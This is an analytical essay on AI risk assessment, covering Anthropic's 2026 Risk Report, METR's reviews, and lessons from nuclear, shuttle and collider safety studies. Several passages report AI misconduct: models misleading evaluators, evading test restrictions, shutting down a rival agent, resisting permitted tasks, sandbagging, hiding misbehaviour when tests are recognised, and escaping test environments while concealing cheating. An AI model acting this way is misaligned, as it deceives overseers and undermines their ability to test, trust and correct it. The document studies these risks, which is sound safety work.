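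A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it has a harmful tendency, it can act on that tendency without being caught, and the safeguards fail to stop it. Claims 2, 3, 4 and 8 are mainly about the tendency, claim 1 is about the ability to act on it, and claims 5 and 6 are about the safeguards. Claim 7 serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, since it covers the possibility that the real danger is missing from the list. The report gives it only two pages, which is short for the question that most troubled critics of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

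Anthropic divides claim 5 by type of threat. It expects safeguards to handle most threats from a model's use inside the company, whether reversible or not. It also expects them to handle "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, such as safety research. For use by customers, Anthropic is less sure of the safeguards but thinks catastrophic harm is less likely in the first place. The report covers reversible threats in about six pages and irreversible ones in about two, though some safeguards described in the longer part presumably apply to both.

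The wording makes it easy to count safeguards twice. Claims 2 and 4 are about expected harm, which already combines likelihood and severity. If Anthropic had called that harm "low" because it assumed working safeguards, claim 5 would count the same safeguards again. A reviewer would need to check each safeguard for this error.

### How the claims combine

The argument depends mostly on claims 1 and 3. If claim 3 is wrong and a model does have severe, pervasive misalignment, the only remaining reassurances are that the model probably lacks strong covert abilities and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

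Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experience with adversarially designed training processes suggests that it is somewhat unlikely, and the company also thinks it somewhat unlikely that the current models' training produced it. Anthropic concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

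Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are largely independent. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts from even odds, that "unlikely" means 20%, and that "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four pieces are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same observation, the probability is no lower than 20%.

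The truth is probably in between. Anthropic knows partly from testing that its earlier models behaved well, and if those tests resembled the current ones, a shared blind spot would weaken both lines of evidence. Two of the four limitations Anthropic lists are problems of this kind. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could spoil its measurements of covert abilities as well as its assessment of alignment. Abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

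The words also leave a great deal of room. Take the chance that a model has pervasive misalignment and strong covert abilities and that safeguards fail, and assume that a catastrophe follows whenever all three are true. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5%, "unlikely" to mean 30%, and "somewhat likely" mitigation to mean an even chance:

$$0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.0075$$

Another might take the same words to mean 0.1%, 5% and a 70% chance of mitigation:

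$$0.001 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.000015$$

These invented readings differ by a factor of 500, yet either reader could fairly call the result "low". If both were yearly figures, the first would be nearly 40 times the British guideline of 2 in 10,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more people, while the second would be well within it.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

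Anthropic had disclosed three of these on 30 July. In each, a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected.

ITmedia also reports results from controlled experiments that Anthropic designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around its test environment's restrictions. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival. It also resisted some permitted tasks, which makes its behaviour harder to predict even though such resistance looks safer.

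How much the break-ins bear on claim 2 depends on their cause. If a model attacked a real company only because it had good reason to think the company was simulated, the test was mainly at fault, but carrying on after seeing signs that the target was real would be evidence of misalignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the configuration error was the better explanation and later backed away from that statement.

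The list of incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

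The wider search is good evidence about break-ins that leave an obvious trace, such as a public web address, but much weaker evidence about misalignment that leaves none. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so counting them separately might obscure their common cause.

### METR's October review

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for independent evaluators, so they did not have that access. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

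Reviewers who see only the internal report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but not whether that evidence is complete. The fourth incident, for example, came to light because someone had to assemble transcripts for METR.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only small changes after its feedback and kept their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto weakens outside review in general, because readers cannot tell how many reviews a company has blocked.

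### Automated research

The second threat model concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The usual fear is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a more capable successor sooner, leaving less time to check that each one is safe.

Anthropic's threshold is a pace of progress twice what it was before AI began to accelerate it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains this as making two years of progress in one. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The threshold is therefore a capability threshold in the usual sense, since crossing it triggers safeguards but does not by itself mean that the risk is too high.

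In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold and kept the risk rating at "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. The company was less confident in its judgment than before, because its best tests of individual research tasks had become too easy to show differences between models. These tests had been one of its main ways to measure progress toward the threshold, and they stopped being useful as the threshold got closer.

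A doubling is hard to measure because someone has to choose a metric for progress, decide when AI assistance began to matter, and estimate how fast the company would have moved without it.

### METR's November review

On 5 November, METR published a second, less reassuring review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

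METR had much better access this time. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, on a companion study of how much AI was accelerating the company's work. They had access to internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

The companion study used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall best guess was that the rate had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

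Both ranges include the threshold of 2. Treating the 95% interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the rate had at least doubled. That figure uses data up to October, when Anthropic had stronger models than in July. An earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

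Two details of the definition could also change the answer. If only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI counts, 80% of a doubling would make the rate about 1.8 times the earlier one, just short of the threshold. But AI was probably already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, which would make the earlier rate too high a baseline and the true acceleration larger than the measured one.

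Staff estimates are inconclusive. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5. The pace of progress had only doubled, so either they overestimated the help or other steps, such as running large experiments, still limited it.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. She concluded from it that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her conclusion is stronger than the review's "plausible", but she was writing in November and the review concerned models from July.

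Risk can still be low after a threshold is crossed, because the threshold is supposed to give a warning before the danger arrives. The disagreement still matters because, if the models had crossed the threshold in July, the safeguards tied to it were already due when Anthropic's August report said it had not yet been crossed.

### What readers could not check

Anthropic could not veto the November review that METR mentions, but it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended heavily on the redacted information. The review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

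Anthropic removed more from the companion study. Rodriguez reports that it cut most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. According to thezvi, it also cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take on trust one of METR's most alarming findings, that no significant bottleneck would stop further acceleration.

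Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's study harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He also promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks, including where the company stood against its own policy.

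His second reason deserves more weight than the first. Publishing methods for faster AI research could do real harm, whereas commercial sensitivity would justify withholding almost anything. But outsiders can't tell which reason applies to which passage. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making any of it public.

METR is also not fully independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also needs the companies' permission to evaluate those models. Critics in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that an organisation can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. In this case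 METR did contradict Anthropic on the threshold, which is some evidence that it can still disagree with a company it depends on.

METR had also reviewed the February report's section on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it worked from a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits. METR's review has two versions because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. Outside review can therefore improve an assessment as well as grade it, if it happens early enough.

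### Chemical and biological weapons

The other rating that rose was for known kinds of weapons, though it went no higher than "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* links the change to the eleven months in which the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its feedback platforms.

Anthropic made this change in retrospect. Its estimate for those months had been too low all along because it had counted a safeguard that was switched off for some users.

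The correction shows why it is useful to state the safeguards a rating depends on. When one of them turns out to have been missing, readers can see which conclusion has to change, although they can't tell by how much when the rating is an adjective.

### Beside a nuclear assessment

Anthropic's report has several of the parts of a nuclear PRA: a stated scope, a list of threats, pathways to harm, an account of the safeguards and a section on limitations. An appendix has about three pages on tests of the company's automated monitoring, the closest equivalent to a nuclear engineer's data on valves and pumps. Anthropic also includes deliberately engineered misalignment, whereas Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations.

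The report covers specific misalignment pathways much more thinly, assessing their risks in about two pages, while Rasmussen's team traced thousands of accident sequences. Two pages leave little room to explain the reasoning behind even a guess, although an event tree as large as Rasmussen's would be mostly guesswork for an AI model.

A PRA also ends with frequencies, whereas Anthropic's report uses adjectives such as "low". Readers cannot add two "low" risks or tell which is larger. Adjectives also have no error bars, so reviewers cannot find them too narrow, as Lewis and colleagues did with those in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Using adjectives avoids false precision, but Lewis and colleagues instead recommended giving upper and lower bounds when data are poor.

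Review was wider in the nuclear case, where about 90 letters of comment on the draft arrived before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final study. METR's two reviews each covered one section and appeared two to three months after Anthropic's report. The report contains one other review of the misalignment section, by Claude. A model can find gaps in an argument, so it is worth asking, but Claude can't count as an independent reviewer of whether Claude models have hidden misalignment.

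Readers struggled with Rasmussen's study because it was obscure, but no amount of effort can recover the passages missing from Anthropic's report. Still, Anthropic chose to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, came to value them because the company revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

### The objection from safety engineers

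Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting most of the practice behind it. They mainly criticize research papers that propose safety cases for AI, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to some of that work in their policies.

The justification for using safety cases in AI is that they have worked in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justifies them only if AI safety cases also use the methods that made them work there. They find some basic errors in published work. One framework goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, omitting the argument that should connect them. An influential paper recommends using "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. But risk cases were originally meant to replace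 safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

Their main criticism is that most proposals for AI start the safety case too late, once the model is finished, and base it on tests finding nothing wrong. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where testing is one step among many and an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. They think a developer should consider the hazards of a new design before building it, and change any training data or methods that look dangerous.

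A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the beginning.

Anthropic's report does better in some respects than the criticised proposals. Two of the four lines of evidence for claim 3 concern training, and Anthropic describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model internally. Anthropic also updates the assessment every few months. But the report covers models that already exist. Employees were using Model 2 heavily by August, so a finding of unacceptable risk would have come too late to prevent that use.

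The aircraft comparison is limited because an engineer can explain why a thicker blade survives a collision with a bird, while AI developers rarely know which training decisions make a model honest. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. Starting earlier would give developers more chances to notice a problem, but they still wouldn't understand how their training decisions affect honesty.

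An update every few months also does not keep up with new models. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. By the time METR published its judgement that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, Anthropic already had two newer models.

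## How much weight the estimates can bear

A risk estimate is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Analysts can give each input a range, but the range for the final result comes from the same event trees and assumptions as the result. If the trees leave out something important, the true risk may be far outside that range. Users of an assessment therefore have to allow separately for the chance that it is wrong.

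### The chance of a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to make this allowance. A calculated risk of one in a billion is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the assessment's argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that it is flawed. The argument must be either sound or flawed, and a catastrophe could happen in both cases, so one multiplies the risk in each case by the chance of that case and adds the results:

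$$\text{total risk} = (1 - f) \times \text{risk if sound} + f \times \text{risk if flawed}$$

The same sum works for frequencies. In the illustrative example, the assessor calculated 1.5 successful attacks in 10,000 years. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, such as a way around all the safeguards that nobody has noticed, and that attacks would then succeed 0.05 times a year, or in about one attempt in six. The expected frequency is:

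$$0.99 \times 0.00015 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.00065$$

That is 6.5 in 10,000 years, more than three times the British guideline of 2 in 10,000. Over three-quarters of this risk comes from the possible flaw in the argument. A tenfold cut in the calculated risk would lower the total only to about 5.1, while halving the chance of a flaw would lower it to 4.0. To meet the guideline with the present safeguards, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure that the argument is sound.

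The 0.05 figure is the hardest to defend, because nobody can say how dangerous an unknown flaw would be. At 0.001 attacks a year, the total would be 1.6 in 10,000, and if every attempt succeeded, it would be about 31 in 10,000. The formula is therefore better for showing that an estimate is too small to trust than for producing a more accurate one.

In Ord and colleagues' example, the stated risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. It would be practically the same if the stated risk were one in a trillion. A very small stated risk therefore mostly reflects the analysts' confidence in their argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano,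 who had assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No physicist can be that sure a paper contains no mistake. Some tiny probabilities are reliable, however. People can calculate the chance of winning a lottery because they know exactly how the draw works.

Serious mistakes are fairly common in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They suggest looking for errors at three levels:

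| Level | Historical error | Possible error in the illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew about heat from radioactive decay | Behaviour in tests does not predict behaviour in real use |
| Model | Designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb overlooked the effect of one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | The safeguards share weaknesses |
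| Calculation | A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because two programs used different units | Someone types 0.01 instead of 0.1 |

The argument is sound only if all three levels are sound, so someone who is 99% sure of each is only about 97% sure of the whole.

The safety report for the Brookhaven collider relied on an analysis that put the risk of destroying the planet below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It had overlooked that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe the planet if it had been destroyed. Their corrected limit was even lower,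 at one in a trillion per year, so the report's conclusion was probably right despite the flaw.

A flaw in a moderate risk estimate may be just as likely to mean the true risk is lower as higher. But if the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw probably means the true risk is higher. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, such as the 99.99% chance of doom that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) attributes to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

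### Engineers, managers and the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

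He found a similar spread in estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' running record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, and three of those failures were in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used about 500 seconds, so each engine had a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per mission, before counting the problems engineers already knew about.

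Rocketdyne's engineers gave a risk about 30 times lower than Marshall's engineers did, so technical knowledge didn't prevent optimism about their own product. The usual lesson, that engineers are more realistic than managers, doesn't explain this gap. The independent engineer, who probably had the least to lose from a high number, gave the highest estimate. Four estimates can't establish a rule, but they are a good reason to ask who produced a number and what that person stood to lose from a higher one.

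This doesn't require dishonesty. Feynman thought managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Ord and colleagues warn more generally that analysts who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that produce it.

Officials also misread warnings as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated the limited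 damage from the Hugging Face incident as a margin of safety.

### The case against extinction probabilities

NASA's estimators could draw on a record of past rockets, but nobody has a comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. Estimates of its probability, often called p(doom), have nevertheless become part of the political debate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

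Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models because of a 10% chance of extinction must therefore be able to justify the 10%. They think a forecaster can justify such a number in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

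Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI for forecasters to do the same. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution provide little evidence about whether developers will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate the frequency of much larger ones. Researchers have no such theory for how technology will progress or how governments will respond to it.

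What remains is personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and had them try to persuade each other for months:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

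Few of them changed their minds. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a good record of predicting other things is a reason to trust a forecaster on extinction. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If events of every probability were mixed together, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably, under a common scoring rule, that the first forecaster was better, so they conclude that nobody could detect the second forecaster's bias.

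That conclusion is too strong. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 different events a 1% chance when the true chance is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about ten of the events would happen, but almost certainly none will. Anyone who scored the 1% forecasts separately would soon notice the error. A forecast of extinction from AI is hard to check this way because it doesn't belong to any set of 1,000 comparable events.

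Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels. They accept forecasts of AI's economic effects or its performance on particular tasks, because these can be checked against what happens. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and that quantitative forecasts are generally good.

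Their objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns extinction and public policy, and they say forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. The objection does not rule out a developer's estimate of how often a particular kind of cyberattack will succeed.

Two writers made a related argument in November 2026 in Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank. They claim no special knowledge of AI but have spent years examining predictions of environmental disaster. They want analysts to examine each pathway to catastrophe and the assumptions behind any precise number. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. A RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The Los Angeles Times'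 *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that RAND researcher Michael Vermeer calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions.

The writers call for examining pathways, which is essentially detailed risk assessment. They are less convincing when they play down misalignment on the grounds that there is no clear evidence of dangerous cases in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so evidence from released models leaves out an important part of the risk.

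### Deciding without a number

A decision made without a probability estimate still implies a tolerance for risk. Suppose a developer expects a release to save 1,000 lives, and the only catastrophe it could cause would kill 8 billion people. If every life counts equally, releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 8 million. A developer that releases the model but refuses to estimate the chance of catastrophe is acting as if it were that low.

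*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing AI with Challenger. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better. The paper treats the difference in evidence between the two cases as one of degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle. That understates the difference, because Feynman could cite nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed.

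Narayanan and Kapoor also make a probability judgement of their own when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies would raise it. Policies that help at any level of risk avoid this problem, but they do not settle whether to release a model or withhold it.

Estimates of narrow scenarios have firmer support. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics and describe the chain of events. In the illustrative example, testers can measure how often someone gets past the account checks, but they still have to guess how many groups will try.

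Some forecasters therefore start with smaller losses. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Events can test the forecasts of smaller losses, but these two figures are no easier to check than other forecasts of catastrophe.

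However, extending a trend from small losses to extinction is risky. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. That line would describe current technology, whereas people are worried about future systems.

### Errors that are more likely with AI

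A pump cannot tell whether it is being tested, but an AI model sometimes can. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real tasks, and that it recognises a share $r$ of tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will observe:

$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - r)\,m$$

If a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the observed rate is 1 in 1,000. Running more tests will make the testers more confident in the wrong answer. To correct the estimate, they need to know $r$, the share of tests the model recognises, and a model that hides its misbehaviour may also hide that it has recognised a test.

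Models can also mistake reality for a test, as may have happened in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. This makes simulation results hard to interpret. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations, but experts still don't know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would follow a model's advice. He also cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but this doesn't establish when a model would start to deceive.

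Tests can also miss abilities. If 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a model all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. That bound also assumes attackers are no better than the testers. If one attacker finds a reliable method and publishes it, the success rate may jump from near zero to near certainty, whereas pump failures don't usually spread this way. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had underestimated how well its models could escape a test environment. According to Breakthrough Journal, training had rewarded the models for undetected cheating, so they had also learned to cover it up.

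Developers also assess their own products, as Rocketdyne's engineers did. At least one of Anthropic's four risk ratings, the one for known kinds of weapons, proved too low, and METR questioned the company's judgement on automated research. The sample is tiny, but with at least one of four ratings flawed, a 1% chance of a flaw looks optimistic.

An assessor should estimate the likelihood and consequences of minor and severe flaws separately, because minor flaws are common and severe ones are presumably rarer. Simply replacing 1% with 25% in the formula would be a mistake. The illustrative frequency would become about 1 in 80 a year, but that calculation assumes the flaw lets one attack in six succeed, whereas correcting Anthropic's rating raised it only to "low".

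The people who make these judgements often don't bear most of the risk. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares technology executives with bankers before the 2008 financial crisis and says many are gambling mainly with other people's lives.

### Partial remedies

An assessor can show how much they don't know by giving a range instead of a single number. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could be anything. One side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a confidence of only 1/6 that a roll will show one, which he calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. A person who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the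 three visible sides has a star, but that number wouldn't show that half the die is unseen.

Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases, the first number is a quarter of the sum of the first two, but the expert claims to know a great deal in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

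If nobody had studied a model's dangers, the model could for that reason pass a regulator's limit on Belief but fail a limit on Plausibility. The limit on Plausibility would at least give the developer a reason to collect evidence.

Safety margins protect less against flaws in the argument than against errors in the inputs. Suppose the developer in the illustrative example improves its safeguards until the calculated frequency is 0.2 attacks in 10,000 years, a tenth of the British guideline. With the same 1% chance of a flaw, the expected frequency is still about 5.2 attacks in 10,000 years. A better margin would reduce the harm even if the argument were wrong, for example by limiting access to a few vetted customers or keeping the ability to withdraw the model.

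Independent assessors can reduce the chance of a flaw. Feynman praised the shuttle's software checks, in which a separate group tested each program as a hostile customer would. That group had found unexpected errors only about six times. Ord and colleagues propose that one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to show the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticizing the other's work. AI Impacts reports that the physicist Adrian Kent wanted debates about potentially catastrophic experiments to include experts with no stake in the experiments.

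A second argument that doesn't depend on the first helps even more. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they added an argument about electric charge, and then another from the long survival of dense stars. Suppose a second team in the illustrative example reaches the same estimate by a different route, also with a 1% chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail in only one case in 10,000, and the expected frequency falls from 6.5 to about 1.55 in 10,000 years. If 10% of the flaws are common to both, which could easily happen when two teams rely on the same tests, the beta-factor model gives about 2.04, just over the British guideline.

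Forecasters can also check old estimates against events. The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two is about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about one in a million. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because people can use them to see who predicts AI progress accurately.

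AI developers can't wait for 135 possible catastrophes, but they can forecast smaller harms that should become more common first. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* recommends agreeing on these precursors in advance, since people may not agree on what counts as "doom". An assessor might forecast 20 AI-assisted break-ins at hospitals next year. If there were 60, the assessor would probably also need to raise the estimate for attacks that kill 50 people. A count of 20 would support the assessor's figures for ordinary criminals but would be much weaker evidence about a rare, highly skilled group.

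## From the assessment to a go or no-go decision

After a developer has estimated the frequency of a catastrophe and the chance that the estimate is wrong, it still has to decide whether to train, use or release the model. If it sets its decision rule after seeing these estimates, it can interpret them in whichever way allows it to proceed. A decision rule prevents this only if the developer writes it down beforehand and the rule leaves few choices open.

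### What a decision rule has to fix

Even when two developers use the same risk limit, they can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. The British guideline, for example, sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 (2 in 10,000) a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The illustrative estimate ranges from 1.5 to 15 successful attacks in 10,000 years, depending on how often the safeguards fail together. A developer that compares the low figure with the guideline will release the model, while one that compares the high figure will not.

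The rule therefore has to specify whether to use a central estimate or an upper bound, a figure that the assessors are fairly sure the true frequency does not exceed. Using an upper bound gives a developer a reason to collect evidence, because narrowing the range of plausible frequencies usually lowers the bound. A central estimate provides no such incentive, since nobody can expect a fair test to lower it. However, the upper bound for a poorly understood risk may be so high that no model could pass.

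If the rule includes a safety margin, like the buffer that Caputo and colleagues propose, the developer has to choose the size of the margin and the type of estimate together. Otherwise, it could add a large margin to a cautious upper bound and count the same uncertainty twice.

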